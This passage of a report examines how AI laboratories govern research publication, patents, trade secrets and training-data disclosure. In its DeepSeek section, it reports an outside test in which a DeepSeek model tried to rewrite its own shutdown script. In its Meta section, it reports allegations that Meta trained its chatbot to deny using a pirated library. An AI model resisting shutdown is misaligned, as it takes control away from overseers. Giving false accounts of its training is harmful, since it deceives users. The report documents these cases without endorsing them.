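Readers would learn most from the Institute if it could publish that inside information, but Anthropic has not said who will decide what the Institute may use. The company expanded its public policy team at the same time. If that team reviews the Institute's papers, their authors could face the same conflict of interest as Brundage did at OpenAI. The 2023 statement is still on Anthropic's website, and the company has not announced a new policy on capabilities research.

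### Microsoft

Microsoft Research has the strongest written commitment to openness. It adopted an open access policy in January 2014, according to ROARMAP, a registry of such policies. When it announced the policy, it quoted an interview in which Peter Lee, then head of the laboratory, gave three motives for doing basic research, one of which included "open publication of all research results."

Under the policy, Microsoft Research authorises its researchers to sign standard publishing agreements on the company's behalf, which avoids the common delay of waiting for a lawyer to sign the publisher's form. Researchers can assign or license the copyright in a paper but cannot give away any other rights, and they must supply a copy for a public archive.

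But under this policy, authors may still need clearance before they submit, since a company can let researchers sign the form and also require a manager to approve the paper first. Microsoft's mild response to Gebru's 2018 study of its face-analysis software is better evidence of a light review.

The tradition seems to have survived at least in part. Microsoft Research's publications index contained about 32,600 items in August 2026, but that total built up over many years and doesn't indicate whether the laboratory now publishes more or less. Recent papers are better evidence, and those listed for October 2025 include one on a method for training language models on unreliable data and a study of how employees promote responsible AI inside large technology companies.

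A DeepMind reviewer might have called the first paper "strategic" if its method could improve Gemini. The second covers office politics at companies like Microsoft, and Google's reviewers in 2020 might well have asked for changes to a paper on that subject. The publication of both papers shows that Microsoft did not ban either subject, but not whether reviewers asked for cuts or how Microsoft treats papers about the models in its main products. No former researcher appears to have publicly described in detail a recent tightening of Microsoft's review.

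### Apple

Apple moved in the opposite direction from Google and Meta. Before December 2016, its AI researchers attended the major conferences but kept a low profile. "Apple is off the scale in terms of secrecy," said Richard Zemel, a computer science professor quoted by Cult of Mac. Researchers blamed some of Siri's troubles on Apple's ban on publishing, which they said cut its engineers off from advances elsewhere. By then Siri had lost ground to Google's and Amazon's assistants, according to a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Apple To Start Publishing AI Research To Hasten Deep Learning* (2016).

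The ban also made hiring harder. 9to5Mac's *Apple AI researchers will be able to publish* reports that, by some accounts, the best people in the field did not want to work for Apple. Many researchers felt they would no longer belong to the scientific community if they couldn't share their work.

Russ Salakhutdinov, Apple's director of AI research, announced at a conference in Barcelona that the company would start publishing its AI research. One of his slides read "Can we publish? Yes." He said openness would help Apple attract and keep talented researchers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016).

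Apple's first AI paper, by Ashish Shrivastava and his colleagues, followed later that month and described a way to make computer-generated images more useful for training. They had submitted it for review on November 15, about three weeks before Salakhutdinov's talk, according to Reisinger (2016) in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*. Apple had therefore presumably cleared at least one paper before it announced that its researchers could publish.

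The slide did not cover who would approve papers or on what grounds. Engadget asked Apple whether the change would apply to many of its findings or only to those it considered safe to disclose (*Apple will publish its AI research*, 2016), and ten years later there is still no clear public answer.

Apple's researchers still publish, sometimes on contentious subjects. Their June 2025 paper "The Illusion of Thinking" reported that reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek failed completely on puzzles above a certain difficulty. Apple was apparently less worried than DeepMind about quarrelling with rivals. An equally harsh paper about Siri would be harder for Apple's reviewers to approve.

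### DeepSeek

DeepSeek became known for an unusually open release in January 2025, when it posted a preprint describing R1, a model for multi-step reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, and let anyone download the weights. In September *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version. In it, DeepSeek disclosed for the first time that training R1 had cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for its base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

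In response to peer reviewers, DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had used and added safety information. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said the company "basically showed its hand" by letting outsiders check and improve its methods. He also warned that it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

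*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay by a researcher on AI governance, argues that DeepSeek disclosed too little and calls for mandatory documentation of training data, ethics review and independent audits. The researcher also questioned DeepSeek's claims about innovation and cost in the paper. Peer reviewers can ask a company for more detail, but they depend on what it is willing to supply.

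Because DeepSeek releases its weights, it has less to gain than Google from hiding a poor test result. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model, repeat the test and publish the result. Releasing weights doesn't require DeepSeek to disclose its training methods, but its reports describe them in detail. Who approves those reports inside DeepSeek is unknown.

In December 2026 DeepSeek tightened its rules for models, but no one has reported a similar change for papers. In a 12-page policy summary dated December 3, it committed to separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. The summary came about a week after a test by Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). In that test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards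 and 12% of the time with them. Separate approval for weights makes sense because anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave the safeguards off.

The Chinese government may eventually have a say in what researchers publish too. In October 2026 it proposed new export controls on AI, which caused worry abroad about access to Chinese models. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply but is not doing so now. If officials applied such controls to technical know-how as well as models, Chinese researchers might need permission to publish from both the state and their employer. That is speculation for now, and no Chinese laboratory is publicly known to have tightened its rules for papers in 2026.

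### What explains the differences?

In the table, "company" marks a company's own statement, "press" marks a press report, and "unknown" means that no reliable public account has emerged.

| Company | What it says it publishes | Who clears papers | What it withholds | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Company: it has not prevented researchers from publishing | Press: FAIR's papers get an additional review. Reviewers unknown | Unknown | Press: extra review from autumn 2025. Present status unknown |
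| Anthropic | Company: research on safety and on AI's effects on society | Unknown | Company: most capabilities research | Company: new institute to publicise its research |
| Microsoft | Company: all research results, as an aim | Company: researchers sign publishers' agreements. Internal approval unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Apple | Press: AI research, with no stated limits | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
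| DeepSeek | Company: open weights. Rule for papers unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Company: separate approval for weights. Papers unknown |

How a company makes money explains part of the pattern. Anthropic sells access to its models, so a paper on how to train a better one gives away part of its product. A safety paper gives away less and strengthens the company's reputation. Apple sells mainly devices, and Microsoft has large software and cloud businesses, so a typical AI paper puts less of their income at risk. But Apple allowed its AI researchers to publish almost nothing before 2016, and its business had not changed much when it reversed that policy.

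A company's competitive position also matters, but companies trying to catch up have made different choices. DeepSeek was a newcomer claiming that it could build a strong model cheaply, and outsiders had good reason to doubt it. Releasing the weights and a detailed paper helped convince them. Meta was also trying to catch up in 2025, but it added a review. Unlike DeepSeek, it was already famous, and it was asking a long-established research laboratory to do more for its products. Google tightened its rules in similar circumstances after ChatGPT was released.

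Hiring is the best explanation for Apple's change, since Salakhutdinov gave it as a reason. Meta took a more expensive approach in 2025 and hired well-known researchers, some from companies that were already secretive. This fits Stern's finding on biologists' pay, since a company that offers less freedom can try to make up for it with money. Meta's approach didn't satisfy LeCun, who already worked there and had helped to build a laboratory that gave researchers more freedom.

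The pressure on a company to allow publication also depends on how freely its rivals let researchers publish. In 2016, a researcher who disliked Apple's ban could go to Google or Facebook and publish freely. Now that Google and Meta have both added reviews, a researcher who wants to publish work on training large models has fewer alternatives, so each company is less likely to lose researchers if it tightens its own rules.

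## How do patents and trade secrets set the date of a paper?

A company that wants a patent has to file an application before it publishes the invention, so patent law can delay a paper even when nobody objects to its contents. The delay need only last days or weeks. A company that prefers to keep the invention a trade secret has no filing date to wait for and may never release the paper.

### How a paper can ruin a patent

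A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, normally for up to 20 years after filing. In exchange, the owner must publicly explain how the invention works. Patent offices grant patents only for inventions that are new on the priority date, the date on which they treat the application as filed. Anything public before then counts against the applicant, including the inventor's own paper.

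Under the European Patent Office's *Article 54 Novelty*, an invention is new if it is not part of the "state of the art", meaning everything "made available to the public" before the filing date in writing, in speech, by use or in any other way. Place and language make no difference, according to the guidelines in the office's *State of the art*. The office's appeal boards have held that a theoretical possibility of access is enough to make a document available to the public, according to a digest of their decisions, xepc.eu's *CLR I C 3.1 General*. A preprint that nobody has downloaded can therefore block a patent, and so can a talk at a public workshop.

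Europe has almost no grace period. Article 55 of the European Patent Office's *Convention on the Grant of European Patents* (2025) excuses a disclosure in the six months before filing only if it resulted from an evident abuse against the applicant or took place at an officially recognised international exhibition. A paper published because a researcher forgot to ask the patent lawyers fits neither exception. If the researcher knowingly defied the company, publication might count as an evident abuse, but the company would have to prove it.

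American law is more forgiving, and lets inventors apply for a patent up to a year after they publish (35 U.S.C. 102(b)(1)). The MPEP's *Grace Period Inventor-Originated Disclosure Exception* (2022), part of the American examiners' manual, explains that the exception covers disclosures by the inventors or by someone who got the information from them. A rival's independent paper during that year can still defeat the application, unless the inventors had already published the same thing. Proving that they had the idea first won't help, because the USPTO, the American patent office, no longer considers the date of invention.

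The American grace period helps a company that mistakenly publishes a paper before filing for a patent, but a company that also wants European patents has to file before the paper appears.

### The 20 days before the Transformer paper

Companies can file quickly in the United States with a provisional application, which describes the invention without the formal claims that define what a patent covers. The patent office doesn't examine it, and it lapses after 12 months. If the company files a full application within that time, it keeps the earlier date for everything the provisional adequately described. European law allows the same 12 months. Lawyers can base a provisional on the draft paper, so they may need only a few days to prepare it.

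Google used this procedure for the Transformer. *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), a later patent on the same invention, traces back to a provisional application filed on May 23, 2017. The same eight people wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which they posted on arXiv 20 days later, on June 12. The European Patent Office's *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023) lists the same priority date and the dates of the patents that followed.

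| Date | Event | Days after first filing |
|---|---|---|
| May 23, 2017 | Google files the first provisional application | 0 |
| June 12, 2017 | The authors post the paper | 20 |
| August 4, 2017 | Google files a second provisional application | 73 |
| May 23, 2018 | Google files an international application | 365 |
| November 29, 2018 | Patent offices publish the application | 555 |
| October 22, 2019 | Google receives US patent 10,452,978 | 882 |
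| December 7, 2022 | Google receives a European patent | 2,024 |

If Google had posted the paper first and filed 20 days later, it could still have obtained an American patent, but the paper would have destroyed the invention's novelty in Europe. Google also used the full year that the first provisional application gave it. The application became public more than 17 months after the paper, so the patent system did not delay the paper any further after the first filing.

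The second provisional was riskier. Any feature Google first described in August would have an August priority date, and in Europe the June paper could count against it. European examiners listed the paper when they searched a later application in the same family. They marked it "L", which can mean that a document casts doubt on a priority claim, though the European Patent Office's *Categories of documents (X, Y, P, A, D, etc.)* lists other reasons for the label. The public record doesn't include the examiners' reason, and the office still granted Google a patent on the original European application.

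Patent filing is therefore a poor explanation for DeepMind's six-month embargo. If 20 days was enough for one of the most important papers in AI, patent lawyers should rarely need six months. The main exception would be a paper whose authors are still adding results, because a provisional application protects only what it describes.

### What makes a trade secret

A trade secret needs no application, and protection can last indefinitely. Section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021) defines trade secrets broadly, to include scientific and technical information, methods, designs and code. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

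The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, which federal judges in California can use, sets three requirements for a trade secret: the information is actually secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has value because it is secret. A fact that an employee has memorised can qualify, but the employee's general skills don't. A researcher who moves to a rival can therefore use years of experience in training models, but not the former employer's unpublished training recipe.

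Publishing a method ends its secrecy, which trade secret protection requires. Anyone who reads the method in a paper has learned it lawfully and may use it unless a patent covers it. Deleting the preprint doesn't help, because people have already read it. The company may still have trade secrets that the paper left out, such as the exact mixture of training data.

A patent application eventually ends secrecy too, because patent offices normally publish it 18 months after the priority date. But they don't publish a provisional application that the applicant lets lapse, so a company can file one, hold back the paper and take up to a year to decide whether to seek a patent or keep the work secret.

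### Papers in trade-secret cases

A company that sues over a stolen trade secret has to show that the information was secret and that it tried to keep it secret. If its researchers could post whatever they liked, a defendant could easily argue that the company hadn't tried. A disclosure check is evidence that the company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, and a record of cleared papers shows what it has released.

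The criminal trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how a defendant can use a company's own publications. Prosecutors accused Ding of copying 105 documents about the chips and networks in Google's AI supercomputers while setting up a company in China. The defence argued that Google's patents had already made much of the technology public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Ding's lawyers also criticised Google's precautions. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents and that some had no confidentiality notice.

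The jury rejected these arguments and convicted Ding in January 2026. In August the judge threw out seven counts of economic espionage for lack of evidence that Ding meant to help China's government, but upheld the verdict on seven counts of trade-secret theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding has appealed. A research paper describing the same systems would have helped the defence as much as a patent did, and perhaps more, since papers often give more practical detail.

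In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets, including source code, by hiring xAI's staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes the order. In March xAI filed a narrower complaint about one engineer, Xuechen Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him.

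xAI said OpenAI wanted to learn about Grok 4, a model it had released in July 2025, and about training techniques that Li understood. Lin dismissed this version in June without permission to amend it. She held that companies routinely ask candidates about past work, and that one could not infer from this that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing.

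The case did not involve a paper, but it helps explain why companies check papers so carefully. Once information has left a company, it is difficult to sue another company that may have received it. The ruling also suggests an underrated benefit of publishing, which is that job candidates can safely present published work. If their employer publishes nothing, they have to describe past projects from memory and guess which details are secret.

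Companies still sue each other over trade secrets. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, and OpenAI countersued on November 27, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). That dispute is about hardware. Lawyers quoted in the summary of Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say these lawsuits are popular because companies are competing for engineers and AI technology has few other legal protections.

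### Three choices for one technique

Suppose a company finds a way to train its models with 15% less computing. It can patent the technique, keep it secret or publish it without a patent.

| Choice | When the paper can appear | What the company gains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Once the company has filed, often within weeks | A right to stop even rivals who find the technique independently | Rivals read about it and use it where nobody can see |
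| Secrecy | When the secret has lost its value, or never | A head start of unknown length | A rival finds it independently and publishes or patents it |
| Publication | As soon as reviewers clear it | Credit, and protection against later patents by others | Rivals use it free of charge |

A company can publish a technique to stop others from patenting it, because nobody who files after it is public can show that it is new. The same novelty rule can invalidate the company's own patent. For decades, IBM published a bulletin to block patents by others. A preprint can do this at almost no cost, provided it describes the technique fully enough for other specialists to use it.

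The defence covers only what the paper describes and obvious variations on it, so a rival can still patent a real improvement. It also fails against a rival who filed first, even if that application is still unpublished when the paper comes out. An embargo keeps the idea from rivals who haven't had it, but if the company hasn't filed its own application, the delay gives a rival who has had the idea more time to file first.

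A company that keeps a technique secret can also lose the right to patent it later. In *Celanese v. International Trade Commission* (2024), a US appeals court held that a company can't patent a secret process if it began selling products made with that process more than a year before filing. It is unclear whether selling access to a chatbot counts as selling a product of its training method. If a rival patents the technique, US law offers some protection to a company that had begun using it commercially at least a year before the rival filed or published.

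### Why AI companies often choose secrecy

Secrecy suits training techniques because patent infringement is hard to detect. A chatbot's users see its answers, not the calculations that produced the model, so a patent owner may have no evidence that a rival copied the method. Trade-secret owners have a similar problem. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* notes that the court in xAI's case against OpenAI never reached the question of how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used its secrets. But a company that relies on secrecy doesn't give its rivals written instructions, as a patent would.

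American courts also make software patents uncertain. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled out patents on abstract ideas that merely run on an ordinary computer. An appeals court extended this reasoning to AI in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), rejecting patents on applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data. A technique that improves the model itself has a better chance of being patented. In September 2025, a panel at the American patent office withdrew such an objection to a DeepMind application for a way to train a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones.

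Patents are also slow. Google waited 29 months for its first Transformer patent, and a technique for training one generation of models may be obsolete within that time. The Transformer is still in use after nine years, but few papers describe methods that last that long.

Even a patent on a lasting idea may cover less than people expect. The abstract of Google's Transformer patents describes an encoder, which processes the input before a decoder produces the output. OpenAI's GPT models use only a decoder, so the patents may not apply to them. Google does not appear to have sued anyone over the design.

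Patents make more sense than trade secrets when rivals are likely to find the same idea or hire the people who know it. Both are common in AI, where several laboratories work on the same problems and Californian employers can't stop staff from joining competitors. Infringement is also easier to detect for some inventions, because outsiders can see how a model's network is arranged when a company releases its weights and the code to run them. A patent also lets researchers publish within weeks, which helps a company compete for them.

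A company has good reasons to patent a new network design and to keep an efficient training recipe secret. A safety test is better suited to publishing without a patent, because it becomes more useful when rivals adopt it.

### How much do the leading laboratories patent?

The largest public count of generative AI inventions with patent filings is in a 2024 report by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. It identified about 54,000 between 2014 and 2023. The Chinese company Tencent had 2,074, IBM had 601, Alphabet had 443 and Microsoft had 377. OpenAI seems to have filed no patents on its research before 2023. It later promised to use its patents only defensively, as long as others did not attack it first.

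These figures are a poor guide to who leads in AI research. Ping An, a Chinese insurer, had 1,564 inventions, more than three times Alphabet's total. The agency also counted related filings as one invention, so a single invention can include several patents. The Transformer family, for example, includes five American patents.

Patent counts lag behind the research because most applications aren't published until 18 months after their priority date. In December 2026, outsiders still can't see most applications with priority dates after early June 2025, so it is too early to tell whether the laboratories that tightened their publication rules in 2025 are filing more patents or keeping more secrets.

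## Why do technical reports say so little about training data?

AI companies now treat the makeup of their training data as a trade secret, but several used to publish it. In 2020, OpenAI published a table of the datasets behind GPT-3. Three years later, it described GPT-4's data in half a sentence. Trade-secret law lets companies keep this information private, and they have a further reason to do so because a list of sources can help authors sue for copyright infringement.

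### From a table to a phrase

Language models learn from text that developers split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A full account of the data would list each source and its share of the training tokens.

| Model | Date of report | What the company disclosed about the data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | Five datasets, with sizes and shares. No origin for two book collections |
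| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | Shares for categories such as books, news and web pages |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | January 2022 | Named datasets with shares, including a book collection called Books3 |
| LLaMA (Meta) | February 2023 | Every source with its share, including Books3 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Public data and licensed data |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | Publicly available data, 2 trillion tokens in all |

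OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), included a detailed but incomplete table of the model's training data. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the mix. Books1 and Books2 made up 8% each, and OpenAI described them only as "internet-based books corpora". According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI had not released either collection.

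Other developers disclosed their training data to different degrees. DeepMind reported in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) that it had tried seven mixtures before choosing one with roughly 30% books. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) names Books3 and lists it as 14.3% of the training mix.

Meta disclosed the most about its training data. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) gave the share and disk size of each source and criticised rivals for relying on undocumented data, such as an entry that read "Books – 2TB". LLaMA did worse than some rivals on a broad test of knowledge, and they suggested this might be because it was trained on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the rivals had used up to two terabytes of books.

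OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) named none of the model's main data sources, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It disclosed some details about the data where they affected test scores. For example, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on part of a set of school mathematics problems and had accidentally included portions of another test in the training data. OpenAI said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how much to publish.

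That July, Meta stopped naming its data sources. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described the data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". The paper still disclosed other details of training, including the learning rates and the 3.3 million hours of chip time it took.

Later reports also described training data in broad terms. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta broke the data down by subject (about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, and the rest code and multilingual text) but did not name the sources. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, list broad categories such as public web data, data from third parties and material from users.

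### How a dataset's name becomes evidence

An author who sues an AI company has to show that the company copied their book. The company can then argue fair use, a defence in American law that allows some copying without permission, depending on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

Meta's table named Books3, so anyone could look up what it was. According to *The Pile* (2021), which introduced the larger dataset containing Books3, the collection came from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. In July 2023 Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and another author sued Meta, and their complaint traced this connection from Meta's table to Bibliotik.

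The same authors sued OpenAI at the same time, as Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta* recounts, but they could not trace its training data in the same way. They had to argue that Books2 was so large that it could only have come from pirate libraries, and they pointed to ChatGPT's summaries of their books. That argument is weaker, so OpenAI benefited from describing its book collections vaguely.

The potential damages are large because American courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work that a company infringed, without proof of financial loss. The top rate is for wilful infringement. A dataset of 100,000 such books could therefore cost a company between $75 million and $15 billion.

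Once a lawsuit starts, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, and a technical report helps them decide what to ask for. In the case against Meta, they sought data mentioned in particular numbered sections of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 papers, according to an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024). They also asked Meta to admit that its "publicly available data" included copyrighted works, according to another order from the same court (2024). The phrase can cover even pirated novels, since anyone can download them.

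### What Meta's staff wrote

Lawyers for authors suing Meta obtained messages and testimony about the company's use of LibGen, a pirate library of books and papers. Their *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes the passages most damaging to Meta. One internal document reads "in no case would we disclose publicly that we had trained on libgen" and warns that press coverage of a pirated dataset "may undermine our negotiating position with regulators".

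Testimony in the same brief describes the choice not to disclose the data behind Llama 2 and Llama 3 as "a decision by our legal department", in which even LeCun had "no input". This is unusually direct evidence of who controls a passage in a company's technical report. The testimony doesn't include the lawyers' reasons, though the document about LibGen suggests some of them.

Meta's staff also worried that the model might reveal what it was trained on. They considered adding titles and authors to the training text, which might have helped Llama cite its sources, but an engineer objected that "we have to be basically 100% confident no one can extract this data". According to the plaintiffs, Meta also trained its chatbot to deny having learned from LibGen, and Touvron acknowledged in testimony that this answer was false.

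Meta had also deleted copyright notices from the pirated books. It said the notices were repetitive and lowered the quality of the data. The plaintiffs replied that Meta had left about 12,000 notices in out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, which it processed at the same time. In his *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the plaintiffs' claim over the deletions. He had already found the copying to be fair use, so his decision did not depend on why Meta had removed the notices.

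Chhabria did consider Meta's motives when it asked to black out large parts of the court filings. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Meta's Sealing Requests* (2025), he called the request "preposterous" and concluded that Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity, not to keep useful information from competitors. He was ruling on court papers rather than the Llama reports, but both concerned Meta's training data. The unsealed filings included the authors' allegation that Mark Zuckerberg had approved the use of a pirated dataset, which Bloomberg Law reported the next day in *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025).

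### The cases in late 2026

The most expensive case so far is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which authors filed in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on their books was fair use, but that Anthropic had broken the law by saving more than seven million pirated books in a "central library". Anthropic faced a trial over damages that could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars and settled for $1.5 billion, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). A judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and owners had claimed their share for about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing separately.

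After Alsup's ruling, a company that bought its books can admit to training on them with less fear, at least in his district, but one that names a pirate library as a source still exposes itself to the kind of claim that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle. The settlement also produced a searchable list of the books it covers, which is more than Anthropic had published about its book collection. The list shows which books Anthropic downloaded, but not which ones it used to train Claude.

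In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Chhabria also ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, but largely because the authors had brought too little evidence. He considered it "highly relevant" that a model might flood the market with competing works, according to the US Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Other authors could succeed with better evidence on that point. Van der Sar explains in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that by September 2026 the only remaining claims were that Meta had distributed pirated books to other users while downloading them. The authors have asked for permission to appeal the fair use ruling, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

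The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and a judge in New York has not yet ruled on fair use. The news publishers in the case assert rights in 10.8 million works. The US government and others support OpenAI. The Wikimedia Foundation took neither side. It argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

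Even a lawsuit may not produce a full list of training data. In a copyright case in California, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, over a 17-year period, that it had used for training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge told Meta's lawyer this "seems rather fanciful to me".

### Did lawsuits cause the silence?

Lawsuits can't explain all of the omissions, because some came first. In 2020, before authors had sued anyone over training a language model, OpenAI didn't explain where the Books1 and Books2 datasets came from. It withheld GPT-4's data in March 2023, about three months before novelists first sued it. But programmers had sued OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub over the use of public code in November 2022, and artists had sued the makers of image generators in January 2023, so OpenAI's lawyers could see that writers might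 sue next.

Competition explains most of what OpenAI withheld better than fear of lawsuits does. Knowing GPT-4's size or hardware would help a rival a lot but would be of little use to a novelist suing over a book. OpenAI itself cited competition, which is some evidence, although a company would be unlikely to write that it was withholding information to avoid being sued. Safety is a better explanation for withholding the training method than for withholding the names of book collections.

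At Meta, fear of lawsuits explains the omissions better than competition does. Meta released Llama 2's weights and described how it trained the model, and in the Llama 3 report it even published the mix of subjects in the training data, which a competitor could use. It left out the names of the sources, which are most useful to a copyright owner. Competition may still have played some part, since a carefully chosen set of sources is valuable, but if it were the main reason, we would expect Meta to have hidden the mix as well.

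The dates at Meta also fit a legal explanation, though less neatly than they first appear to. Kadrey and the others sued Meta on July 7, 2023, and Meta released Llama 2 on July 18. Eleven days is a short time to change a policy, so the lawyers may have decided earlier, perhaps after the June lawsuit against OpenAI. Meta also released Llama 2 for commercial use, whereas it had offered the first LLaMA only to researchers. Commercial use can weaken a fair use defence, so Meta had more to lose from naming Books3 even without a lawsuit.

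Privacy explains little of the change, since naming Books3 would not have exposed anyone's private life. Meta wrote more about personal data in the Llama 2 report than it had for the first LLaMA. The report described removing sites with a lot of information about private individuals, while *Dolma* (2024), which catalogues what other developers disclosed, records nothing on that subject for the first LLaMA. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a halt to ChatGPT in the country only at the end of March 2023, after OpenAI had published the GPT-4 report.

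Data-licensing deals may partly explain why OpenAI said so little about GPT-4's training data, which its report said included licensed data. Contracts can require confidentiality, and a publisher that sees a competitor on the list of paid sources will ask for money too. Licensing can't explain the lack of detail in the Llama 2 paper, since Meta described all its data as publicly available.

### What the law now requires

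Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to do the same for older ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

The Commission published a template for these summaries in July 2025. Companies must:

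- give the approximate size of the data, in broad ranges;
- name the large public datasets they used;
- list the websites that supplied the most text, generally the top 10% of the domains they collected from;
- state whether they licensed content from copyright owners, without having to name them;
- state whether they used data from customers or text that other AI models had written.

Under the template, Meta would have had to disclose much more about Llama 2 than it did, but it might not have had to name Books3. Companies need to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public datasets they used for that type of content. Books made up about 1.8% of the first LLaMA's data, based on the disk sizes Meta published. A dataset below the threshold can still be important to a model.

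California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

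xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also objected that the law was too vague and took its property without compensation, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports.

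Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4 to suspend California's AI training data law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July, California told that court that the law requires companies to disclose only facts that help consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). An opinion was due later in 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

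xAI's trade-secret argument is stronger for some topics than for others. A rival could learn something from a precise list of sources, especially unusual ones. It would learn almost nothing from a statement that the data includes copyrighted works, which is true of practically any large collection of web pages.

### How much do the summaries tell a reader?

CAIDP, which supports the California law, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies working to comply. A summary that meets the law's minimum could still disappoint most readers. A novelist checking whether a company copied a particular book would learn that the data includes copyrighted material, but not which titles. A researcher would learn when collection began, but could not work out the mix of data. How specific a company must be about its sources will probably depend on how regulators and courts interpret "high-level" in the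 law.

Hugging Face and a group of Swiss institutions published early examples of the European summary, for SmolLM3 and Apertus respectively. Both developers had already documented their data in far more detail than the template requires. The summary should be more informative when a company that has published only broad categories has to list the websites it used most.

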